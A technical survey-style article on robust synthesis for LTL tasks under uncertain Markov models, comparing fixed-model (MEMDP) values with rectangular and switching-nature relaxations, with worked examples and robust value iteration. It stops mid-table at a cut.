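# Rectangular uncertainty sets versus fixed-but-unknown dynamics in robust LTL synthesis

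## Background: one task, several models, one policy

Robust LTL synthesis is the problem of computing one controller that completes a given task with the highest probability it can guarantee when the system's random behaviour is uncertain. The user writes the task in linear temporal logic (LTL). The uncertainty is represented by several models of the same system that have different probabilities. Work on the problem comes from formal methods (the branch of computer science concerned with proving that systems meet their specifications), control theory and operations research.

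The usual algorithms merge the models into a larger uncertainty set in which the probabilities for each state and action vary independently of all the others, a property called rectangularity. They then let an imagined opponent, "nature", pick the worst probabilities afresh at every step. Merging makes the computation tractable, but it can also yield a guarantee far below the probability that a policy achieves when one of the original models holds from start to finish, which is often the situation the modeller had in mind.

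### Markov decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state-action pair, a probability distribution over next states. This distribution is called a *row* because it fills one row of a transition table. P(s, a, s′) denotes the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A *run* is the resulting infinite sequence of states and actions. For LTL tasks, each state is also labeled with the set of atomic propositions, simple facts such as "at the depot", that hold there.

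A *policy* (also called a strategy, scheduler or controller) picks the actions. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, gives the most general form, in which a policy maps every finite path (the history so far) to a probability distribution over the available actions. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action. A *memoryless* policy depends only on the current state. *Finite-memory* policies fall between the memoryless and the fully general ones. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018) describes them as Moore machines, which have a finite set of memory values, a rule that updates the value after each step, and a rule that picks the next action from the current state and memory value. Once the MDP and the policy are both fixed, no choices remain, so every LTL task has a definite probability of success.

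### Tasks in linear temporal logic

An LTL formula is true or false of an entire infinite run, or more exactly of the sequence of labels along it. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the language has operators for time. X p ("next p") holds if p is true one step later. p U q ("p until q") holds if q becomes true at some point and p is true at every step before that. Two more operators follow from these. F q ("eventually q") abbreviates "true U q", and G p ("always p") abbreviates ¬F¬p, so that p never fails. For a delivery robot, three short tasks show the range:

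- Reach: F depot. The robot gets to the depot at least once.
- Avoid: G ¬stairs. The robot never enters the stairwell.
- Visit forever: G F depot. At every moment another visit to the depot still lies ahead, so the robot visits it infinitely often.

LTL formulas can be combined freely. For example, *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments* (Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli, 2012) combines reaching and avoiding in one task, where a car that shares a road with a pedestrian must avoid a collision until it reaches the end of the road.

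A reach task becomes true at a definite step, and an avoid task can become false at one. The visit-forever task, G F depot, differs in a way that matters for computation, because no finite part of a run settles it either way. Even after a thousand visits, the run may never return to the depot.

### How an automaton decides a task

A deterministic automaton is a finite machine that reads the labels of a system run one at a time. It is deterministic because its current state and the label it reads determine its next state, so each run of the system produces exactly one run of the automaton. An automaton for finite words accepts a word if it ends in an accepting state. An infinite run has no last state, so acceptance has to depend on which states the automaton visits infinitely often.

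A *deterministic Rabin automaton* makes this precise with a finite list of pairs (H, K), where H and K are sets of automaton states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, it visits H only finitely often and K infinitely often. (Some papers write the pair in the opposite order.) For every LTL formula there is a deterministic Rabin automaton that accepts exactly the label sequences satisfying the formula, and, as Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli note, existing tools construct it automatically. The robot's three tasks need only two states each:

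| Task | Automaton states | How the state changes | H (finitely often) | K (infinitely often) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F depot | waiting, reached | "waiting" becomes "reached" at the first depot label and stays there | none | reached |
| G ¬stairs | safe, broken | "safe" becomes "broken" at the first stairs label and stays there | broken | safe |
| G F depot | away, at depot | the state matches the latest label | none | at depot |

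The automaton state records everything about the past that matters to the task, so a policy may need it as memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives an example. A car starts in a state where action a leaves it in place and action b takes it to a petrol station, from which it drives back. All transitions are deterministic. The task is to visit the station exactly once, written in LTL as (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p), where p marks the petrol station. A memoryless policy picks b in the starting state with the same probability before and after the visit. If that probability is zero, the car never reaches the station, and if it is positive, the car returns to the station again and again with probability 1. So every memoryless policy, randomized or not, fails with probability 1. The automaton for this task has three states, for no visit so far, one visit, and more than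 one. A policy with access to that state can always succeed by picking b at "no visit" and a at "one visit".

For a single known MDP, the automaton state is all the memory a policy needs. One pairs each system state with an automaton state and looks for the best memoryless policy on the pairs. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) states that this policy induces a finite-memory policy with the highest satisfaction probability on the original MDP. The memory makes the result harder to inspect. *dtControl2+ε* (2026), which presents a tool that writes controllers as decision trees, notes that the model checker Storm gives memory states as bare numbers, so a condition such as "automaton state ≤ 2" has no visible connection to the formula.

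### The problem with several models

A multiple-environment MDP (MEMDP), as Raskin and Sankur named it, replaces the single MDP with a finite list of MDPs, M₁ to Mₖ, that share their states, actions and labels and differ only in their transition probabilities. *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) lists hidden-model, contextual, latent, concurrent, multi-scenario and multi-model MDPs as other names for essentially the same thing. One model on the list is in force for the whole run. The policy observes the state at every step but never observes which model is in force.

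Let Pr(Mᵢ, π, φ) be the probability that policy π satisfies task φ in model Mᵢ. The *worst-case satisfaction probability* of π is the smallest of these numbers over the list, and the problem is to find a policy that makes it as large as possible:

$$\sup_{\pi}\ \min_{i}\ \Pr(M_i,\pi,\varphi)$$

Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, call this quantity the universal value. The name *fixed-model value* is a reminder that the model is assumed to stay fixed. The formula uses a supremum rather than a maximum because in some MEMDPs policies can get arbitrarily close to a value that none of them attains. Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2011), in *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications*, pose the LTL problem for a general uncertainty set of transition probabilities instead of a list, and maximize the worst-case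 probability over that set.

Much of the difficulty comes from having to choose the policy before the worst model is selected. Computing a separate optimal policy for each model therefore does not solve the problem. Someone who could identify the model before the run would use its optimal policy and guarantee the minimum of the individual optima over all models. This minimum is an upper bound on the fixed-model value and can be much larger.

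Maximizing the worst case also differs from maximizing the average. Bordais and Raskin compare the universal value with a "prior" value, for which each model has a known probability of being the true one and the policy maximizes the weighted average of its success probabilities. A policy that succeeds with certainty in a model of weight 0.95 and never in the only other model has an average of 0.95 and a worst case of 0. The average is the natural target when the weights come from a credible source, such as long records of how often each model applied. The worst case needs no weights, but it gives an implausible model as much influence as a likely one, so the modeller has to choose carefully which models to include.

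The worst-case success probability is a lower bound, not a forecast. Under the definition in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), an optimal robust strategy with value p succeeds with probability at least p against every possible nature and exactly p against some nature. How informative this bound is therefore depends entirely on which natures count as possible.

When there are several possible models, memory also provides evidence about which one is in force, because a policy can remember past states and actions and act on what they indicate. *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes* makes identification the goal and constructs policies that reveal the true model in the long run. In robust synthesis, the evidence is worth collecting only as far as it raises the worst-case satisfaction probability. An experiment that identifies the true model may use up the time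 for the task or lead to a state from which the task is impossible.

### Where disagreeing models come from

Many of the disagreements are statistical. Transition probabilities in applied work are usually estimated from data, and different datasets give different rows of the transition matrix. Suilen and colleagues note that even a fully described system can be too large to build as an explicit model, so analysts sample it, which introduces sampling error. *Online MDP with Transition Prototypes* (2024) gives the example of a medical decision-maker who has local hospital data, a model from a national cancer research institute and an international meta-analysis, each of which may lead to a different policy.

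Continuous dynamics are another source of uncertainty. A robot's position varies continuously, but an MDP has finitely many states, so planners divide the space into cells and treat each cell as a state. The chance of moving from one cell to the next depends on where in the cell the robot is, so no single probability is right for the whole cell. *Asymptotically Optimal Stochastic Motion Planning with Temporal Goals* (2014) uses a bounded-parameter MDP, which gives each transition a range of probabilities, and combines it with an automaton for the task. According to its analysis, the computed policy converges to an optimal one as the cells become finer. More computation therefore reduces this kind of uncertainty, but not the kind caused by missing data.

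The models can also be rival hypotheses, each a complete and coherent account, of which only one can be correct. In Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli's example, a pedestrian either intends to cross the road or does not, and each intention has its own Markov chain of movements. Their worst-case problem also lets the pedestrian's model change during the run. Raskin and Sankur describe a treatment guideline that has to work for two populations of patients that no diagnosis can separate. The doctor can adapt the therapy to a patient's response, but the patient belongs to one population throughout. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) studies the related case in which the state itself is partly hidden, and mentions domain experts who disagree about how to model a problem.

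These sources differ in how the rows are related. A patient's population influences the response to every drug at every stage, so learning one row gives information about the others. The same is true in Suilen and colleagues' example of a drone flight, where the day's weather sets the transition probabilities all over the map. A robot, however, may enter the same cell at a different point on each visit, so the cell's effective row may change between visits.

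### The two-door example

A very small MEMDP is enough to make these differences computable. It has two states, "outside" and "inside". In "outside" there are two actions, a and b, each an attempt to get in through one of two doors. An attempt either succeeds or leaves the system outside. Once inside, the system stays inside whatever the action. The models differ in the two rows for "outside":

| Action taken outside | Model 1: inside | Model 1: outside | Model 2: inside | Model 2: outside |
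|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The models agree that one door is good and the other bad, and they disagree about which. The system starts outside, and the task is to be inside within two attempts, which in LTL is X inside ∨ XX inside. The automaton for the task counts attempts:

| Automaton state | After the label "inside" | After any other label |
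|---|---|---|
| start | two left | two left |
| two left | done | one left |
| one left | done | failed |
| done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed |

The automaton's single Rabin pair has H = {failed} and K = {done}, so it accepts a run exactly when the run eventually stays in "done" forever. The state "start" exists because the automaton reads the initial state's label before any action is taken, and the formula does not depend on that label. The automaton is therefore in "two left" when the policy makes its first choice.

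If the first attempt fails, the system is still in state "outside", and only the automaton state has changed, to "one left". A memoryless policy must then use the same door again, or repeat the same random draw between the doors. A policy that uses the automaton state as memory can try one door first and the other second.

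## Deciding what nature may choose and building the uncertainty set

In both models of the two-door example, exactly one door is good, and it is the same door at every attempt. If the rows for a and b vary independently, both doors may be bad. If nature chooses again before the second attempt, the good door may change. A robust analysis can allow independent rows or repeated choices without allowing the other, and each can lower the guarantee.

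The literature often conflates nature's freedom to give unrelated rows to different state-action pairs with its freedom to give one pair different rows on different visits, partly because of how the term "rectangularity" entered it. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, took the word from the economists Epstein and Schneider and defined it over whole sequences of decisions, so that nature's current choice of a row does not limit its later choices. This definition allows both freedoms. Suilen and colleagues treat them as separate rules of the game between policy and nature, as do He and Parker (2026) in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, which extends robust MDPs to several players who move simultaneously.

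### Whether the rows are linked

An uncertainty set 𝒫 is a set of transition functions that each assign one row to every state-action pair. For a MEMDP, 𝒫 is the finite list P₁ to Pₖ. The set 𝒫(s, a) consists of the rows that members of 𝒫 assign to (s, a). The set 𝒫(s) consists of the row tables, with one row per action, that they assign to state s.

- 𝒫 is *state-action rectangular*, or (s, a)-rectangular, if it equals the Cartesian product of the sets 𝒫(s, a) over all pairs. Any row allowed for one pair can then occur together with any row allowed for another.
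- 𝒫 is *state rectangular*, or s-rectangular, if it equals the Cartesian product of the sets 𝒫(s) over all states. Rows for different actions in the same state may depend on each other, but rows in different states may not.
- 𝒫 is *non-rectangular* if it is not even state rectangular, which means that some rows in different states are linked.

Suilen and colleagues illustrate the difference with one small MDP and three sets. Let x be the probability that action a leads from state 0 to state 1, y the probability that action b does the same, and z the probability that the only action in state 2 leads back to state 0. If x, y and z can each take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, the set is state-action rectangular. If x lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and y must equal 2x, while z can still vary independently, the probabilities for the two actions in state 0 depend on each other, so the set is only state rectangular.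 If z must also equal x, the probabilities in states 0 and 2 depend on each other too, so the set is non-rectangular.

The two-door set is state rectangular but not state-action rectangular, because the models differ only in the state "outside", where the rows for a and b change together. If there were a second pair of doors further in, with a again the good door in model 1 and b in model 2, the set would be non-rectangular, and a policy could use what happened at the outer doors to choose between the inner ones.

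### Whether nature may choose again

A *static* nature picks one transition function from 𝒫 before the run and keeps it. A *switching* or *dynamic* nature picks a row at every step, even for a state-action pair the run has already visited. A switching nature is a function ν that maps the history h, the current state s and the chosen action a to a row ν(h, s, a). How much the links in 𝒫 constrain this function depends on what nature knows when it chooses.

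The names for these two kinds of uncertainty vary. Suilen and colleagues trace "static" and "dynamic" to Iyengar (2005). Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently drew the same distinction but used "stationary" and "time-varying". Researchers who study interval Markov chains, which have probability ranges but no choice of action, use "uncertain Markov chain" semantics when nature's choice is fixed and "interval MDP" semantics when nature chooses again at every step. The last name can mislead, because an interval MDP is also a type of model, and nature can choose its probabilities either once or at every step.

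Papers that share this vocabulary also differ slightly in what they let nature do. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the conference version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui let a time-varying nature fix a sequence of transition matrices in advance, so the rows depend on the time but not on the path. They then show that a nature that alternates moves with the controller achieves the same value. In *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wang and Atia (2026) give nature more freedom from the start, letting it react to the complete history and randomize.

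Crossing the two decisions gives four cases:

| | Nature chooses once | Nature chooses at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Linked rows | One listed model holds for the whole run | One listed model holds at each step, possibly a different one at the next |
| Independent rows | One model holds for the whole run, but its rows may come from different listed models | Any listed row may appear at any visit |

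A MEMDP belongs in the top left cell, which gives the fixed-model value. The bottom right cell gives the rectangular value. In the two-door example, the bottom left cell includes a building in which both doors are always bad.

An example for the top right cell shows the effect of switching alone. Take a system with two positions, left and right, and a single action. Under model 1 the system always moves to the left position, and under model 2 it always moves to the right. The system starts on the left, and the task is to occupy the same position at two consecutive steps at least once. Under either fixed model, the task succeeds with probability 1 within two steps. If nature alternates between the models, starting with model 2, the system changes position at every step and the probability of success is 0, even though all rows at each step come from a single listed model. Grand-Clément (2026)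 uses these two models, with rewards instead of a temporal task, in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*.

### What nature knows when it chooses

Once nature can change the transitions over time, the order of moves within a step matters. Grand-Clément distinguishes three models of time-varying transitions. In all three, nature's choices can depend on the earlier states and actions.

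| Model | What nature sees of the current step | What it must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Post-state, post-action | The state and the action | One row from 𝒫(s, a) |
| Post-state, pre-action | The state only | A table from 𝒫(s), with one row per action |
| Pre-state | Neither | A complete transition function from 𝒫 |

Any choice nature can make before seeing the state is still available after seeing it, and the same holds for the action. The nature that chooses after the action is therefore the most powerful of the three, and any policy's guarantee is lowest against it.

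The post-action nature also makes links between rows irrelevant. It chooses a single row at each step, for a state-action pair it already knows, so a condition tying that row to another never constrains its choice. Grand-Clément proves that replacing 𝒫 with the smallest state-action rectangular set containing it leaves the possible post-action natures unchanged. The same holds for the pre-action nature with the smallest state rectangular set. Only a pre-state nature still has to respect links between different states.

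An example from Suilen and colleagues shows how much the order of moves can matter within one state. Actions a and b both lead to a reward of either 50 or 100. The probability that a gives 50 equals the probability that b gives 100, and nature can set this shared probability anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action, it chooses 0.9 after a and 0.1 after b, so the expected reward is 55 either way. If nature cannot see the action, its best choice is 0.5, which makes the expected reward 75. The same happens with the doors. With a single attempt, the best guarantee is 0.1 if nature sees which door the policy tries, but a policy that picks a door at random can guarantee 0.5 if nature does not. Suilen and colleagues point out that work on state rectangular sets needs the assumption that nature cannot see the last action, but often leaves it unstated.

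The pre-state case is harder to analyse. Nature must act on a probability distribution over the current state, so its problem resembles a partially observable MDP, where the decision-maker never sees the state directly. The policy may also do better if it changes over time. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with a discount factor of 1/2, the best policy that always mixes its actions in the same proportions guarantees 3/10, while a policy that uses a different mixture at the first step guarantees 5/16.

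When nature sees the state and can switch models, remembering the past does not help a policy predict which model will apply next. For discounted rewards, Grand-Clément shows that some memoryless policy is optimal against both the post-action and the pre-action nature. A policy for an LTL task must still remember the automaton state, but it cannot improve its guarantee by experimenting to identify the true model.

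### Matching nature to the physical system

An unknown constant should be modeled with linked rows and a static nature. For example, if a drone carries a parcel of unknown weight, the rows are linked because the weight affects how the drone responds everywhere on the map, and nature is static because the weight stays the same throughout the flight. Raskin and Sankur's two patient populations can be modeled the same way.

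Weather also links the rows across the map, but whether nature should be static depends on how long the weather lasts compared with the run. A single wind condition may describe a twenty-minute flight fairly well. Over a week of deliveries the wind will change, so nature should be able to change it too. A pre-state nature describes the wind best because the wind does not respond to where the drone is or which way it turns. A post-action nature could make the wind strong over whichever street the drone had just entered and weak everywhere else.

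Motor wear does not exactly fit either a static or a switching nature. It affects many rows at once, so the rows are linked, and it increases slowly and never reverses. A static nature rules out the increase, while a switching nature can make the motor new and then worn out again within two steps. A fixed level of wear is usually a reasonable approximation for a short run. For a long run, the modeller can add the level of wear to the state, if the larger model is still small enough to solve, or accept the pessimism of a switching nature.

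Independent rows suit local uncertainty. For example, the point at which a robot enters a cell has little to do with the other cells, so a switching nature with independent rows is a close approximation. When an engineer estimates rows from separate experiments, the errors are also independent, but each true row is constant, so independent rows with a static nature fit this case.

Wang and Atia give three reasons why deployed dynamics differ from the model: inaccurate estimation, non-stationary environments and unexpected perturbations. Estimation error is fixed during a run, while the other two can vary, so a single uncertainty set that covers all three will model at least one of them wrongly.

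Tasks such as G F depot complicate the choice further because they concern infinite runs, over which few physical parameters stay fixed. A static nature is then an idealization, sound as long as the system operates under one condition. Iyengar warned that the opposite assumption, that nature's choices are all independent, is not always appropriate and is "particularly troublesome in the infinite horizon setting".

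### From a list of models to a rectangular set

Suppose the modeller has k models and wants a state-action rectangular set. The construction treats each state-action pair separately, so it is enough to follow one pair. Let a drone attempt to land, with three possible next states:

| Next state | Model 1 | Model 2 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Crashed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
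| Still in the air | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

There are three common ways to turn the two columns of probabilities into a row set:

1. Keep just the listed rows. Nature then chooses between model 1's row and model 2's row.
2. Take their *convex hull*, which consists of all weighted averages of the listed rows. Giving each model a weight of one half yields landing, crash and in-the-air probabilities of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25.
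3. Take an *interval set*. For each next state, record the smallest and the largest probability in any model, and allow every row that respects these bounds and sums to 1.

The listed rows lie inside the convex hull, and the hull lies inside the interval set. With only two possible next states, as at the doors, the hull and the interval set are equal, but with three or more the interval set can be larger. In the landing example, the interval set contains the row (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which is neither model's row nor any average of the two. It combines model 1's low chance of landing with model 2's high chance of crashing.

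The extra rows can lower the worst-case probability of success. Suppose a drone still in the air after the landing attempt will succeed with probability 0.5. The overall probability of success is then 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.70 in model 1 and 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75 in model 2. The worst row in the convex hull also gives 0.70, because an average of two rows cannot give a lower probability than the worse of them. The worst row in the interval set gives 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. This bound is lower, but intervals need only two numbers per transition, however many models there are.

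Adding averages does not change the value here because a switching nature selects one row at a time, but it can change the value for a static nature whose rows are linked. At the doors, trying a and then b succeeds with probability 0.91 in both original models. In the average of the two complete models, each door opens with probability 0.5, so the same policy succeeds with probability only 0.75. Someone who wants the value for the two listed models alone should therefore not add their averages.

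The last step is to combine the row sets of all pairs freely, which is where the number of models grows. If the k models disagree at n state-action pairs, keeping just the listed rows already gives up to kⁿ different fixed models. For the two doors, k and n are both 2, so there are four:

| Door a opens with probability | Door b opens with probability | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Model 1 |
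| 0.1 | 0.9 | Model 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Added |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Added |

Adding a building with two good doors is harmless because it cannot be the worst case, but a building with two bad doors contradicts the one fact the two models share. In a grid of 100 cells with four actions each, rectangularity turns two models that differ everywhere into 2⁴⁰⁰ models, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. In most of them, a drone's parcel is heavy for some moves and light for others. A state-rectangular set, which keeps the actions in each cell together, would still contain 2¹⁰⁰ models, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, though it would add none in the two-door example.

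All of these are fixed models, and switching gives nature still more options. With two attempts at the doors, a post-action nature needs a response to each of the two doors at the first attempt and to each of the four possible sequences of doors at the second. These are six decisions with two options each, so there are 2⁶ = 64 deterministic switching natures, compared with two models in the original problem. With convex hulls or intervals, both numbers are infinite.

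Taking the minimum and maximum probabilities across models can produce intervals that violate a condition standard algorithms rely on. He and Parker, like Suilen and colleagues, allow a lower bound of zero only when the upper bound is also zero, so that every row for a pair has the same support. If a transition is impossible in model 1 and has probability 0.2 in model 2, its interval runs from 0 to 0.2 and violates the condition. Wang and Atia show why zero is special with an example in which a state leads to a permanent goal with probability ε at each step and otherwise stays put. The system eventually reaches the goal with probability 1 for every positive ε, but with probability 0 when ε is zero. A modeller whose models disagree about which transitions are possible should check the condition before giving the intervals to a solver.

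### Why merging the models is safe

The rectangular answer is still a valid guarantee for the original problem, even with so many implausible models added, because merging only adds to nature's options.

For each pair (s, a), let U(s, a) be the row set, built in any of the three ways, so that it contains the row Pᵢ(s, a) of every listed model. Let 𝒩 be the set of all switching natures that choose their rows from these sets, and let Pr(π, ν, φ) be the probability that policy π satisfies task φ against nature ν.

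For each listed model Mᵢ, consider the nature νᵢ that ignores the history and always responds to (s, a) with Pᵢ(s, a). It belongs to 𝒩, because all its rows are allowed. Against νᵢ, every finite path has the same probability as in Mᵢ, namely the product of the policy's action probabilities and the entries of Mᵢ's rows along the path. The probabilities of finite paths determine the probability of every LTL task, so Pr(π, νᵢ, φ) = Pr(Mᵢ, π, φ). The worst nature in 𝒩 is at least as bad for the policy as any particular νᵢ, which gives, for every policy π,

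$$\inf_{\nu\in\mathcal N}\Pr(\pi,\nu,\varphi)\ \le\ \min_i\ \Pr(M_i,\pi,\varphi).$$

Taking the best policy on each side yields

$$\sup_{\pi}\inf_{\nu\in\mathcal N}\Pr(\pi,\nu,\varphi)\ \le\ \sup_{\pi}\min_i\ \Pr(M_i,\pi,\varphi).$$

The left side is the rectangular value and the right side is the fixed-model value. The first inequality is more useful in practice because it applies to the policy that an algorithm returns. If a policy succeeds with probability at least 0.8 against every switching nature, it also does so in each of the original models.

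The argument does not depend on convexity or the form of the task, but both sides must use the same class of policies. If only the right side is restricted to memoryless policies, the second inequality can fail, because the best history-dependent policy may guarantee more against a switching nature than the best memoryless policy achieves in the fixed models. The row sets must also contain the true rows, so a set built from three expert models offers no protection when all three experts are wrong in the same direction.

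The proof does not bound the gap between the two values, which can be large. Nilim and El Ghaoui state the corresponding inequality for expected costs, where the switching problem gives an upper bound instead of a lower one. They call the switching problem a relaxation and solve it because the problem with fixed matrices "seems to be hard to solve".

### Sets estimated from data

When the uncertainty comes from limited data rather than rival models, the analyst builds a set that contains the true transition function with high probability. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in a paper also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use an observed history of the system to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β, then look for the policy with the best worst case over that region. If the region does contain the true parameters, the policy performs at least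 as well as the computed worst case, so this guarantee holds with confidence 1 − β. Enlarging the region to make it rectangular cannot reduce that confidence, because the larger region contains the original one.

Intervals are the simplest choice. If an action was taken N times in a state, then by Hoeffding's inequality the observed frequency of a given next state is within √(ln(2/γ)/(2N)) of its true probability, with probability at least 1 − γ. For N = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.043. To cover all transitions at once, one can divide γ equally among them. With 400 state-action pairs and three next states each, there are 1,200 transitions and the margin grows to about 0.073. Suilen and colleagues also describe L1 sets, which limit the total deviation of a whole row from its estimate instead of bounding each entry separately.

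Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that intervals can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They prefer a *likelihood region*, which contains all transition matrices under which the observed data would not be too improbable. For one action, let F(i, j) be the observed frequency of moving from state i to state j. The region consists of the matrices P with

$$\sum_{i,j}F(i,j)\,\log P(i,j)\ \ge\ \beta.$$

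The left side is largest when P = F. Let δ be the difference between that maximum and β, so that δ measures how much worse than the best fit a matrix may be. Subtracting both sides from the maximum turns the condition into

$$\sum_i D(f_i\,\|\,p_i)\ \le\ \delta,\qquad D(f\,\|\,p)=\sum_j f(j)\log\frac{f(j)}{p(j)},$$

where fᵢ and pᵢ are the i-th rows of F and P, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are equal.

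In this form, δ is a budget that all rows share. A matrix may depart far from the data in one row only if it stays close to the data in the others, so the region is non-rectangular. To solve the problem row by row, Nilim and El Ghaoui *project* the region, which means they find the values each row can take when the other rows are chosen as favourably as possible. The other rows then match the data exactly and use none of the budget, so the condition on row i becomes D(fᵢ ‖ pᵢ) ≤ δ, and every row receives the entire budget. When nature combines the projected rows freely, a model with 100 states allows matrices whose total divergence is 100δ, although the statistical analysis had ruled out anything above δ.

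Iyengar criticized a 2002 report by the same two researchers for giving a recursion that minimizes over each row separately without discussing whether nature's choices were independent. He argued that such a recursion gives the worst-case value only if the choices are independent. For a likelihood region they are not, so the projection changes the problem itself.

The estimation also pools observations from different times, which makes sense only if the transition probabilities stayed constant while the data were collected. The computation then drops this assumption. Nilim and El Ghaoui acknowledge that they derive their sets under the stationary model, which suits statistics, but solve the time-varying model, which suits computation. If the probabilities are constant, the result is sound but pessimistic. If they drift, letting nature change them over time does not make the set valid, because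 its confidence level was calculated on the assumption that they were constant.

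## Computing a policy by robust value iteration on the automaton product

Once every state-action pair has its own row set, nature's worst row for one pair no longer depends on its choice for any other, so an algorithm can update the states one at a time. Wolff and colleagues built a synthesis procedure for LTL on this fact. It turns the task into the problem of reaching certain states in a larger MDP, which dynamic programming can solve:

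1. Translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton.
2. Form the product of the MDP and the automaton, and give each product state a copy of the row sets of its system state.
3. Find the accepting end components, the parts of the product where the policy can stay forever and satisfy the task with probability 1.
4. Remove the other end components, so that the value equations have a unique solution.
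5. Run robust value iteration.
6. Read off the best action in each product state and turn the result into a finite-memory policy.

### Forming the product

The product pairs each system state s with each automaton state q. From (s, q), action a leads to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′), where q′ is the state the automaton enters from q when it reads the label of s′. The automaton is deterministic, so q and s′ determine q′. Each row of the product therefore has the same probabilities as the corresponding row of the original MDP, and the row set U(s, a) applies unchanged to every pair (s, q).

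In the two-door example, two system states and five automaton states make ten pairs, of which a run can visit only five:

| Product state | Situation | Where either door can lead |
|---|---|---|
| (outside, two left) | No attempt yet | (inside, done) or (outside, one left) |
| (outside, one left) | One failed attempt | (inside, done) or (outside, failed) |
| (inside, done) | Inside in time | Itself |
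| (outside, failed) | Two failed attempts | (inside, failed) or (outside, failed) |
| (inside, failed) | Inside too late | Itself |

The copies of a row set are independent, so nature may give door a one row in "two left" and another in "one left". If the modeller wanted independent rows but a static nature, this step drops the static restriction. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the task is to get heads on the first toss and tails on the second. A fixed coin with heads probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is never below 0.09. In the product, the two tosses belong to different automaton states, so nature can set the probability of heads to 0.1 on the first toss and 0.9 on the second, which lowers the probability of success to 0.01.

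### End components

An *end component* is a set of product states, with some actions kept in each, such that the kept actions never lead out of the set and connect every state in it to every other. A policy that rotates through all the kept actions stays in the set forever and visits each of its states infinitely often with probability 1. The component is accepting if, for some Rabin pair (H, K), none of its states has its automaton part in H and at least one has its automaton part in K. The state (inside, done) forms an accepting end component by itself.

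Under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats forever form an end component with probability 1, so a run that satisfies the formula almost surely ends up in an accepting one. The highest probability of satisfying the formula therefore equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component.

The other end components interfere with the computation. Let a state w offer two actions. "Wait" leaves the system in w, and "go" leads to an accepting end component with probability 0.6 and to a dead end with probability 0.4. The equation for the best value is

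$$V(w)=\max\{V(w),\,0.6\},$$

and every number from 0.6 to 1 solves it. An iteration that starts from 0 finds the correct value of 0.6, but one that starts from 1 never moves. Even with the correct value, "wait" appears as good as "go", so a policy that picks any maximizing action may wait forever.

Wolff and colleagues avoid this by transforming the product into an equivalent *stochastic shortest path* problem, in which the run eventually ends. One can do this by merging each non-accepting end component into a single state and keeping only the actions that may leave it. Merging doesn't change what a policy can achieve, because inside the component it can reach any state with probability 1 and take any exit from there. In the transformed product, every policy eventually reaches either an accepting end component or a dead end, so the value equations have exactly one solution.

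### Iterating the values

The algorithm sets V to 1 in the accepting end components and to 0 in the dead ends. It starts all other states at 0 and sweeps over them repeatedly, applying

$$V_{k+1}(s,q)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in U(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_k(s',q').$$

For the two doors, this takes a few lines by hand. With one attempt left, a door that opens with probability p has value p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p. Nature picks the lowest p in the row set, which is 0.1 for both doors, so

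$$V(\text{outside, one left})=0.1.$$

With two attempts left, the value of a door is p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9p. Nature again picks 0.1 for either door, which gives

$$V(\text{outside, two left})=0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19.$$

The rectangular value is therefore 0.19, although trying a and then b succeeds with probability 0.91 in both original models.

This product has no loops among its undecided states, so two sweeps give the exact answer. If the task is instead F inside, with no limit on the attempts, the system can stay outside for any number of steps. The values after successive sweeps are then 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on, following 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which approaches 1 without reaching it. A common rule is to stop when no value changes by more than a small threshold; *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* uses 0.001. Here that rule ends the iteration after 45 sweeps at about 0.991,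 so the error is nearly nine times the threshold. When the iteration starts from 0, stopping early can only understate the guarantee, because Vₖ is the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal within k steps under the policy.

### Finding nature's worst row

Every update contains a smaller optimization problem, the minimum over the rows in U(s, a). For intervals, sorting solves it. Give each next state its lower bound, then distribute the remaining probability in order of increasing value, filling each next state to its upper bound before going on to the next. Suppose a robot tries to move to a neighbouring cell near a stairwell:

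| Next state | Value | Interval | Added to lower bound | Worst row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 0 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
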